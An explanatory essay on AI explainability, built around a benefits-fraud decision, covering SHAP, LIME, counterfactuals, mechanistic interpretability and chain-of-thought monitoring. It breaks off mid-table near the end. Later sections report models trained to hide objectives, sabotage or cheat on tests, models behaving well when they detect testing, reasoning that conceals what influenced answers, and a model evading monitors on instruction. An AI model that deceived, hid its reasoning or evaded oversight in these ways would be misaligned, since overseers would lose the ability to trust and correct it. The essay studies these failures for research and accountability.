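Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each category of text, which produced 208 concepts for film reviews. Another program scored how closely each review matched each concept, and their model learned to predict these scores and add them up. At first, it was one to five percentage points less accurate than an ordinary model. They closed most of the gap by setting a concept's training score to zero whenever the concept belonged to the wrong category for that text.

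This correction can give a zero to a concept that the text does express. If a reviewer loves a film but complains about the acting, the right category is "positive", so "poor acting" gets a zero. A concept trained this way partly represents the answer, so someone who reads it as a reason for the answer may be misled.

Gao and colleagues looked for readable parts at a much lower level. They forced most of the model's weights to zero during training, leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Then they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which closes a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single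 or double, and a later step copies this information to the end of the text.

The best evidence that they understood the circuits is that they predicted one of the model's mistakes. One circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the whole text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. The model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models.

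These models are unlikely to become useful to an agency. Gao and colleagues picked three tasks that looked simple, spent about a day on each and still could only partly explain how the model did one of them. They don't expect the method ever to produce a leading model, because it needs so much computation. A circuit for quotation marks is also far from a reason that an officer could put in a letter, so this work is mainly useful to researchers trying to understand ordinary models.

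Steerling-8B comes closer to what the officer needs. The company Guide Labs built it with more than 33,000 named concepts, using a program to label over a trillion words and pieces of words. When the model chooses its next word, the score for each candidate is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and from an extra channel for whatever they miss. People can therefore measure how much information passes through that channel. Madsen and colleagues report that larger models relied more on the named concepts. A user can also reduce a concept's influence and see how the text changes.

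The sum is exact only for the last step. An ordinary network still determines how strongly each concept applies, so a reader might learn that "financial hardship" favoured a certain word without learning why the model detected hardship in the file. The performance figures are the company's own, and the comparison with other models doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. Madsen and colleagues conclude from smaller experiments that the concepts reduce performance slightly, and that the reduction doesn't grow with model size. If other researchers confirm this, Rudin's view of the trade-off will look more plausible for text than it did in 2018.

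In Leonelli's design, a language model reads the claimant's documents and proposes facts, and a Bayesian network makes the decision. A Bayesian network is a diagram of facts joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for how each fact depends on others. Experts would draw it from the legal conditions for the benefit. In his invented case, the language model reports that an applicant is unemployed but finds weak signs of a regular income. The network has an arrow from employment to income, so it detects that these findings conflict and has the language model check again, using only evidence such as bank statements. The second reading finds no income, and the network calculates an 87% probability that the applicant is eligible.

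An applicant could then challenge a particular fact or one arrow in the diagram. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody knows how to turn a language model's confidence into probabilities that the network can properly use, or how to ensure that the model recognises the relevant facts however people phrase them. If the model misread a letter, the system would produce a tidy record of a wrong decision, and officials might trust that record more because it is tidy.

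Still, the design puts the unreadable step where the officer can check its result. She can't judge whether a fraud score of 80% is right, but she can read the claimant's letter to see whether it mentions a hospital.

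## Are explanations computed after the decision true to the system?

The agency may keep the vendor's closed model and buy software that explains each score after the model produces it. Rudin objects that no separate explanation can match a complicated model in every case. But the officer only has to explain one score, so the explanation only has to match the model in that case.

Suppose somebody runs the claimant's file through the model with and without the two suspicious facts, and leaves everything else as it was.

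| Facts in the file | Fraud score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Late form only | 30% |
| Two changes of address only | 40% |
| Both (this claimant) | 80% |

The late form alone adds 10 points and the moves alone add 20, but together they add 60. A method that gives each fact a single number has to assign the extra 30 points to one of these facts or split them between the two.

### Fitting a formula around one claimant

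Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Their idea was that a simple formula may imitate a complicated model well enough in the neighbourhood of one case. For the fraud model, LIME would work like this:

1. The program makes many altered copies of the claimant's file, each with some of the facts removed.
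2. It runs every copy through the model and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, and the copies most like the real file get the largest weights.
4. It finds the points for each fact that, added together, come closest to the recorded scores.
5. It shows the officer the few facts with the most influence and their points.

In the fourth step, the program minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

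where *f*(*z*) is the model's score for copy *z*, *g*(*z*) is the formula's score for it, and π(*z*) is the weight of the copy.

With two facts, there are only four copies to try. If LIME gives them equal weights, the late form gets 25 points and the moves get 35. As it puts more weight on the copies closest to the real file, the figures rise towards 40 and 50. The model and the claimant stay the same, and only the setting for what counts as "close" changes.

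Ribeiro and his coauthors admit that a model may behave so irregularly, even around one case, that no simple sum describes it. They note that the program can measure how well the formula fits and report this to the user. With equal weights, the formula in the benefits case gives the claimant 72.5% instead of 80%, and it is also off by 7.5 points on each of the other three copies. An officer who saw only "25" and "35" would not know about these errors.

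### Sharing out the points

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who contributed. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's score among the facts used to produce it, and called the method SHAP. It adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score changes when each fact is added.

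| Order | Late form adds | Moves add |
|---|---|---|
| Late form first | 30 − 20 = 10 | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Moves first | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average | 25 | 35 |

The two averages add up to the 60-point rise. In effect, the method has split the extra 30 points equally between the two facts. The general formula for fact *i* out of *n* facts is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(S ∪ {i}) − *v*(S)]

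S stands for each possible group of the other facts, and *v*(S) is the score when the model has only the facts in that group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in that group come before *i*. With two facts, it is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee show that only this way of dividing the score among the facts meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the score, a missing fact gets no share, and a fact's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. These are good reasons to call the division fair, but the claimant may be asking for something else.

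Most models can't score a file with gaps in it, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other people's files and averages the results. A common shortcut treats the facts as independent, so the model may score people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. If a model uses 300 facts, they also form far more groups than any computer could try, so SHAP has to estimate each fact's contribution from a sample of groups.

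The people whose values fill the gaps also determine the baseline, the score the method starts from. The calculation above used somebody who filed on time and hadn't moved, which gave a baseline of 20%. If the vendor instead compares the claimant with people in temporary housing, all of whom have moved twice, the baseline rises to 40%, her moves get no points, and the late form gets all 40 that remain. Both calculations are correct, but a claimant who read the second would think her moves hadn't affected her score.

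Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) report in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Integrated Gradients, a related method for neural networks, generally did worse in their experiments when the baseline was each feature's average value than when it was each feature's lowest value. They add that nobody can tell in advance which baseline suits a task without knowing a lot about the data and the model.

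### Looking for the smallest change

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different for a decision to change, to help them understand it, contest it or get a different one in future. As the title suggests, the vendor can keep the model closed, provided that somebody can run it.

The program searches for the file *x*′ that is most like the claimant's file *x* but gets the other result:

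minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≤ 50%

The function *d* measures how different two files are. Changing either of two facts in this claimant's file would reverse the decision. If she had filed on time, her score would have been 40%, and if she hadn't moved, it would have been 30%.

The program's designer has to decide whether one late form is a smaller change than two moves, and nothing in the model determines the answer. A letter that mentioned only the late form would be true, but the claimant wouldn't learn that the moves had been just as necessary to the result.

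### One score, several answers

The methods give different numbers for the same two facts because they measure different things.

| Method | Late form | Moves | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 25 | 35 | A fair share of the rise from 20% to 80% |
| LIME | 25 to 40 | 35 to 50 | The fact's points in a formula fitted around this file |
| Counterfactual | 40 | 50 | How far the score falls without that fact |

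The difference can decide whether the claimant gets paid. Suppose the officer learns that the form was late because of a hospital stay and wants to disregard the lateness. If she subtracts its Shapley value from the score, she gets 80 − 25 = 55%, which is still over the threshold, so the payments stay stopped. If she runs the file again without the late form, she gets 40% and restores them. The Shapley value is correct, but it doesn't measure how much the score would fall if that one fact were removed.

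*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) recommends treating explanations as statistics that summarise a model. People know that an average income can be accurate and still be useless for working out what one person can afford. Readers need the same caution with explanations, but the word "explanation" doesn't encourage it.

These numbers describe only how the model uses late forms and moves, not whether either is good evidence of fraud. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) examines the step scientists take from a faithful account of a model to a claim about the world. A benefits officer takes the same step whenever she reads "moves: 35 points" as a reason to distrust someone.

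### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets.

One dataset described each criminal defendant by seven facts. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings of the facts, so those that one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom for the other. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the most important words in the same place. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would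 be a perfect match).

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Two methods based on tiny changes around a case consistently agreed with each other, and both disagreed with Integrated Gradients, which measures from a baseline. But users don't seem to choose a method by the question they want answered. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses gave either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or no way of deciding.

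*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it more often. This may make the explanations less confusing for users, but the methods can still agree on a wrong explanation.

An explanation can also change because the model has changed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that when they retrained models from a different random start, the order of importance among factors was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. This happens when two factors are closely correlated, as income and debt relative to income often are, because the model can rely on either. Their preprint concerns rankings across a whole dataset, so the figure doesn't apply directly to one claimant's letter. Each explanation may still be faithful to its own model. But if the agency retrains its model every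 year, two claimants with identical files might get different reasons.

### No better than guessing?

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more troubling result about SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods. Their theorem covers any method with two properties. The contributions must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. If the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each fact, then each fact's contribution must also depend only on its own curve.

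Suppose the officer wants to use such a method to find out whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the claimant's score. Let *a* be her chance of answering correctly when the truth is "raise", and *b* her chance when the truth is "lower". The theorem says that for the hardest models of each kind,

*a* + *b* ≤ 1

A coin toss, which gives her one half each time, does equally well. The proof constructs two models that respond to income in opposite ways near the claimant. The models also differ far from her, so that income gets the same contribution in both. Someone who sees only the contribution can't tell the models apart.

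The theorem applies to models flexible enough to contain such pairs, as neural networks usually are. It doesn't apply to a plain weighted sum, which these methods describe correctly. It also concerns the worst case, and the vendor's model might be far from that case, so the researchers tested real networks too.

They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. To find the right answers, they took 20 cases per network, moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, and recorded how the output changed. Then they checked whether each method could predict the direction of the change and whether the output would change much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that look only at the neighbourhood of a case sometimes did much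 better on the tabular data, but no better on the images.

People use SHAP as if it predicted the effect of a small change, though a defender could fairly say it was never offered for that purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival, but even a value of zero doesn't establish that.

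Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show how this can happen in a model with only two facts.

| First fact | Second fact | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 (the case to explain) |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

When the first fact is "yes", the second makes no difference to the output. Yet SHAP gives the first fact a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25. With neither fact known, the average output is 0.75, and learning the first raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. If the second fact is already known, the average is 1.25, and learning the first lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and loss cancel out, so the first fact scores 0.

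Létoffé and colleagues blame the averaging and want to keep Shapley's formula. They would replace the average score with a logical test of whether a group of facts is enough to guarantee the result. In the benefits case, neither the late form nor the moves alone would guarantee a flag, but together they would, so each would get half the credit. That split fits the counterfactual answer better than 25 and 35 do. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also proposes corrected scores and reports experiments that exposed the flaws in the existing SHAP tool.

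Another repair is to score groups of facts instead of single facts. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions, and that scores for groups can avoid this failure. The officer's screen would then show "late form and moves together: 60 points", and nobody would have to split the combination's 30 points between the two facts.

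Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, doubt that better formulas will be enough. They consider every model that could have given the claimant 80%, then rule out those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative only if the remaining models are less complex as a group. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size, and so are counterfactuals for smooth functions in general. They become informative if the developer can vouch that the tree is small, or that the score never changes faster than a known rate.

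That standard is stricter than an appeal requires. "With the form on time, your score is 40%" is true of the claimant's file even if the model behaves erratically on other inputs. But it doesn't show that filing on time will protect her next year, when she is a year older and may have moved again. For that, she would need the kind of guarantee Günther and colleagues describe.

The latest evidence is mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a test in which researchers altered 116 features inside a language model and compared the effects with SHAP's predictions. For how much a feature mattered, the correlation between the two was 0.256 in one version of the test and 0.279 in the other, which is weak but better than guessing. For whether a feature pushed the output up or down, there was no significant relationship. An officer needs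 the direction even more than the amount. However, a fraud model that uses a table of facts may be easier to explain than a language model.

### Explanation in place of transparency

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada raise an objection that would hold even if every explanation were faithful. They argue that "transparency" used to mean that outsiders could read an institution's documents or data for themselves, but in debates about AI it has come to mean that the institution describes what it is keeping hidden. The vendor builds a second, simpler model to explain the first, then gives the public the explanation and keeps the first model secret. This seems to meet the demand for openness, which makes the secrecy easier to defend.

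They compare this with the European Central Bank, which resisted releasing raw information, arguing that transparency also meant presenting information in a way the public could understand. This meant the bank could decide what the public heard. A party with an interest in the outcome can shape the explanation of an AI decision in the same way.

Busuioc and her coauthors argue that journalists, scholars and regulators could examine a model on behalf of ordinary people and challenge misleading explanations of it. They are responding to the usual defence of explanations, which is that ordinary people couldn't understand the model anyway. If the model is secret, outside examiners have to guess how it works, which makes it much harder for them to raise the alarm.

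This is a strong argument about forums, but full disclosure wouldn't help the officer, because she can't read the model's weights. She needs an explanation, and somebody independent needs enough access to check it. To check a counterfactual, that person only needs to run the model on the claimant's stored file. The danger Busuioc and her coauthors describe arises when the vendor offers the explanation so that nobody will ask to check it.

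### What a limited explanation is good for

An engineer can use an explanation that is only roughly right, because she can test what it suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Once LIME had pointed to the word, anyone could confirm the problem by counting, and checking a wrong word would have wasted a few minutes of the engineer's time.

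*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a similar case for science, where researchers often learn from deliberate simplifications. Oh argues that an imperfect explanation can justify a new hypothesis if researchers state the explanation's limits and test the hypothesis against evidence. The argument covers only scientific models whose internals researchers can inspect, so it supports a benefits agency's use of such explanations only if the vendor gives the agency enough access to run similar tests.

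An appeal can work in the same way. If the letter names the two changes of address, the claimant may reply that she moved once and that a clerk entered the move twice. She knows which record to check and can correct it, and it hardly matters to her whether the moves were worth 35 points or 50. If the letter had named the wrong fact, however, she might have used her only appeal to argue about something that made no difference, and unlike the engineer, she can't run the model to find out.

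The agency can prevent this by running the file again before it sends the letter, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest. It would change each fact that the explanation names, alone and in combination with the others, and record whether the score falls below the threshold. With two facts, that takes only three extra runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend querying the model directly, but the number of runs grows quickly as the question broadens. They estimate that it would take roughly 20,000 runs to find out with over 90% reliability whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in ten features.

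The letter could then say: "Our system gave you a fraud score of 80%. If your form had been on time, the score would have been 40%, and if you had not changed address, it would have been 30%. Either difference would have kept your payments going." The officer can defend every sentence at a tribunal. If the tribunal asks why two moves and a late form should count so heavily against anyone, she will need evidence about real claimants, which no explanation of the model can provide.

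## How much can developers see inside a large language model?

Suppose the vendor replaces its fraud model with a large language model that reads the claimant's whole file, including her letters, and recommends whether to stop her payments. Methods such as LIME and SHAP become harder to use, because deleting one word from a letter seldom deletes one fact. But the company that developed the language model, unlike the benefits officer, can record the activity inside the model as it runs and read its chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before its answer.

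### Why the weights explain so little

A language model is a neural network that turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers. The last layer gives a score to every token the model could write next. The developer has all the weights and can repeat every step of the calculation, but no person picked the value of each weight for a reason. Training set the weights through many small adjustments that made the model's predictions better.

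Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". If ordinary software stops a payment, a programmer can look for the line of code responsible, but a language model has no such line.

Reading the activity of single neurons, the model's basic units, doesn't help much either. Anthropic's researchers expected each neuron to stand for something, and a few did, but most responded to many unrelated words and concepts. Amodei attributes this to superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several of them.

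| Concept in the letter | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | 1 | 0 |
| Moving house | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Late form | −0.5 | −0.87 |

An engineer who sees −0.5 on the first neuron can't tell whether the letter is about a move or a late form. If only one concept is present, she can tell by looking at both neurons. If the letter mentions both the move and the late form, their patterns add up to −1 and 0, the exact opposite of the pattern for a hospital stay. A model can still work despite such overlaps because any one text involves only a few of the concepts it has learned.

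### Finding concepts and changing them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a model's internals what it is computing. One of its main tools, the sparse autoencoder, takes advantage of the fact that few concepts are present at once. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and rebuilds the model's activity *h* by adding up a few of them in amounts *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

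‖*h* − Σ *a*<sub>i</sub> *d*<sub>i</sub>‖² + λ Σ |*a*<sub>i</sub>|

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many patterns. Researchers call each pattern a feature and name it by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be about 3%.

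A feature's name is only a guess until someone changes the feature and checks how the output changes. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace how features activate one another, in chains they call circuits. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and then "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". According to Amodei, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

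The most detailed recent work of this kind comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activity there would alter the activity at the last layer, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

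*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>]

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activity at layer ℓ, *h*<sub>final</sub> is the activity at the last layer, and E is the average. Multiplying the activity by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> translates it into the form it would usually take at the last layer, where the model's own weights can convert it into a score for each word. This gives a short list of words for any point in the calculation. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

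The researchers gave a Claude model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then replaced the "spider" part of the activity with "ant" and left the rest alone, and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 questions of this type, such a swap produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animal worked only at earlier layers than swapping the number did, which we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has. This suggests that the animal swap doesn't work merely because the "spider" pattern contains a little of "8".

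An engineer would still be wrong to treat the lens's words as a list of reasons for the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, but only naming an author depended on it.

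A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. To continue a text with lines of even length, a model must keep track of how long each line is, yet no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked for the count. So "foreign" might have affected the recommendation even if it didn't appear while the model read the claimant's letter. If it did appear, the engineer would still have to swap it out to learn whether it had any effect.

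The lens also accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that fit in a single token. The part it covers matters more than its size suggests. On 90 questions, the researchers split the pattern for an unspoken concept into the part the lens can read and the remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder.

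The company ran the experiments on its own models. Outsiders can try the method on any model whose weights they have, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Finding an unknown fault in a model is harder than explaining how the model counts a spider's legs. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei says that in an Anthropic exercise of this kind, some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. Four teams and one model are too few to show how much the tools contributed.

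Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger test. They trained 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. The auditor, another AI system built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

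With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool used a second AI system to write many varied openings for the model to complete, which raised success to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that read or altered the internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. They made the auditor slightly worse on the models with the more robust training against disclosure.

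Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need access to a model's internals, and these results are stronger evidence against the tools than against that access. One of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A better auditor might have followed it up. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention another 2025 exercise, in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

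Real faults may be harder to find than these planted ones, because the researchers added each behaviour with a short burst of extra training, which may leave unusually clear traces. Other tests have been easier still. An AI auditor in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor cleared two harmless models and identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not trained to hide it.

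Looking inside a model may be especially useful for detecting when it behaves well in a test because it has picked up signs that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens during safety tests. When they removed those concepts, harmful behaviour could appear that an auditor reading only the model's original answers would have missed.

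### What the model writes before it answers

Most developers can study a decision more easily by reading the model's chain of thought. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, one pass through its layers. Whatever it writes becomes part of its input, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later, much as a person uses scrap paper.

A model can do short calculations internally. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered 49 without writing any steps. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, each at a later layer. Because the number of layers is fixed, a long enough calculation won't fit in them, and the model has to write some of it out. The answer then depends on the written steps, so someone who reads them sees part of the calculation that produced it.

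But the text may leave out something the answer depended on. Suppose an earlier officer left a note in the claimant's file saying "probably another cheat". The note could influence the recommendation as the model's layers process the file, and the model could then write a page about late forms and changes of address without mentioning the note.

Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint, such as a remark that suggests a wrong answer. When the hint influences the answer, they check whether the model mentioned it. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports one with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer.

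| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the chain of thought and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who read the chain of thought would have found a mention of the hint in nearly 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for someone who saw only the answer. The benefits officer would normally see only the answer. Professional evaluators are sometimes in the same position. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, could read the chain of thought of OpenAI's newest model but not that of the model before it.

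The figures slightly overstate how much the chain of thought reveals, since a model can mention a hint without making clear that it relied on it. They also come from tests in which researchers planted the hints and knew what to look for. When a real file contains hundreds of remarks, nobody knows in advance which one the chain of thought should mention.

### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

Developers increasingly have a second AI system, a monitor, read the chain of thought and look for misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what the model did and why, based on what the monitor sees. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test. In the first, OpenAI changes something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor must determine whether the change affected the answer. In the second, the monitor must identify the steps the model took to solve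 a problem. In the third, it must determine whether the model's output has some property, such as cheating on a programming task.

The score is the share of bad cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flagged everything would catch every bad case but score 0, because it would clear none of the innocent ones.

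OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse at most lengths of text, and monitors that saw everything, including the model's actions, generally did worse too. Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did better than before, but still not as well as those that could also read the reasoning.

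Much of the decline occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, and more of them are empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared texts of similar length, several of the gaps mostly closed.

The gap remained in two sets of tests. In one, which used health questions, OpenAI's change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. This fault matters most to the benefits officer, because it would give her a plausible, well-written but wrong reason to put in her letter. Oddly, Astra's final answers in the same set mentioned the change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The open-weight models' reasoning had revealed more about what influenced them than their answers had, so neither the reasoning nor the answer is always more reliable.

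Astra can also do much more without writing anything. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the tasks Astra can complete this way may have become about ten times as long, measured by the time a person would need. If a model can do a task entirely within its layers, the scrap-paper argument no longer applies to that task, and the text may contain nothing relevant.

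Astra is also better at following instructions about what its chain of thought should contain. OpenAI considers this undesirable because text that the model can shape on request is weaker evidence of what happened inside it. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI told it to, though the company saw no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. These tests were artificial, and in OpenAI's other evaluations Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. This is only limited reassurance for an agency that wants reasons, since a model that follows restrictions can still leave out why it recommended something.

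OpenAI doesn't yet know why control over the chain of thought increased. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or punish the text during training, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture weren't responsible. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra's architecture uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can calculate for longer before writing. The safety experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

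OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses beyond a limit unless it finds another way to show that its models behave well outside training. It is studying whether monitors could read the models' internal activity instead of their text, which would rely on mechanistic interpretability.

### Amodei's brain scan and Nanda's doubts

Amodei argued in his 2025 essay that this work was urgent and could succeed. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan highly likely to find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He feared that very powerful AI might come first. Even so, he opposed making companies perform such scans, because nobody yet knew what a law should require.

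Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He accepts that there is reason to look inside a model, because a deceptive one can tell its examiners whatever they want to hear. But he doubts that current lines of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable safety checks for superintelligent systems. He would use interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

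Nanda's main difficulty is proving that a model is not deceptive. A researcher who finds a circuit for deception has learned something definite, but one who finds none may have missed it. Nanda asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of the model, 99%, or 99.99%. In the discussion under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations captured at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they tried to explain. Nanda added that a feature's exact value can carry information that its name doesn't mention, which is also a problem in concept bottleneck models.

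Nanda has since moved further from the original ambition. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explains that his team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now works on problems where it can measure success on today's systems. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one thing in a model's activity, such as whether a user is asking for something dangerous. It can be useful even if nobody understands the rest of the model.

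Amodei and Nanda agree on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Amodei wants a scan that finds most problems, while Nanda denies that any method will rule out deception in a system cleverer than its examiners. They could both turn out to be right. On the more immediate question of what a scan can find, the evidence so far favours Nanda's caution. Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, and the best tool still missed it in 42% of runs. The J-lens, which came out after both essays, is a real advance in reading and changing single concepts, but it misses the length of a line while the model is using it, so it can't show that nothing else is there.

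### What a developer could truthfully tell the agency

The officer wants the developer to tell her where one recommendation to stop one person's payments came from. This is a smaller problem than detecting a deceptive superintelligence. If the developer stored the file, the model version and the full chain of thought, it could honestly make some statements about the recommendation's origin but would have to refuse to make others.

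| Statement | Evidence it needs | Can the developer make it today? |
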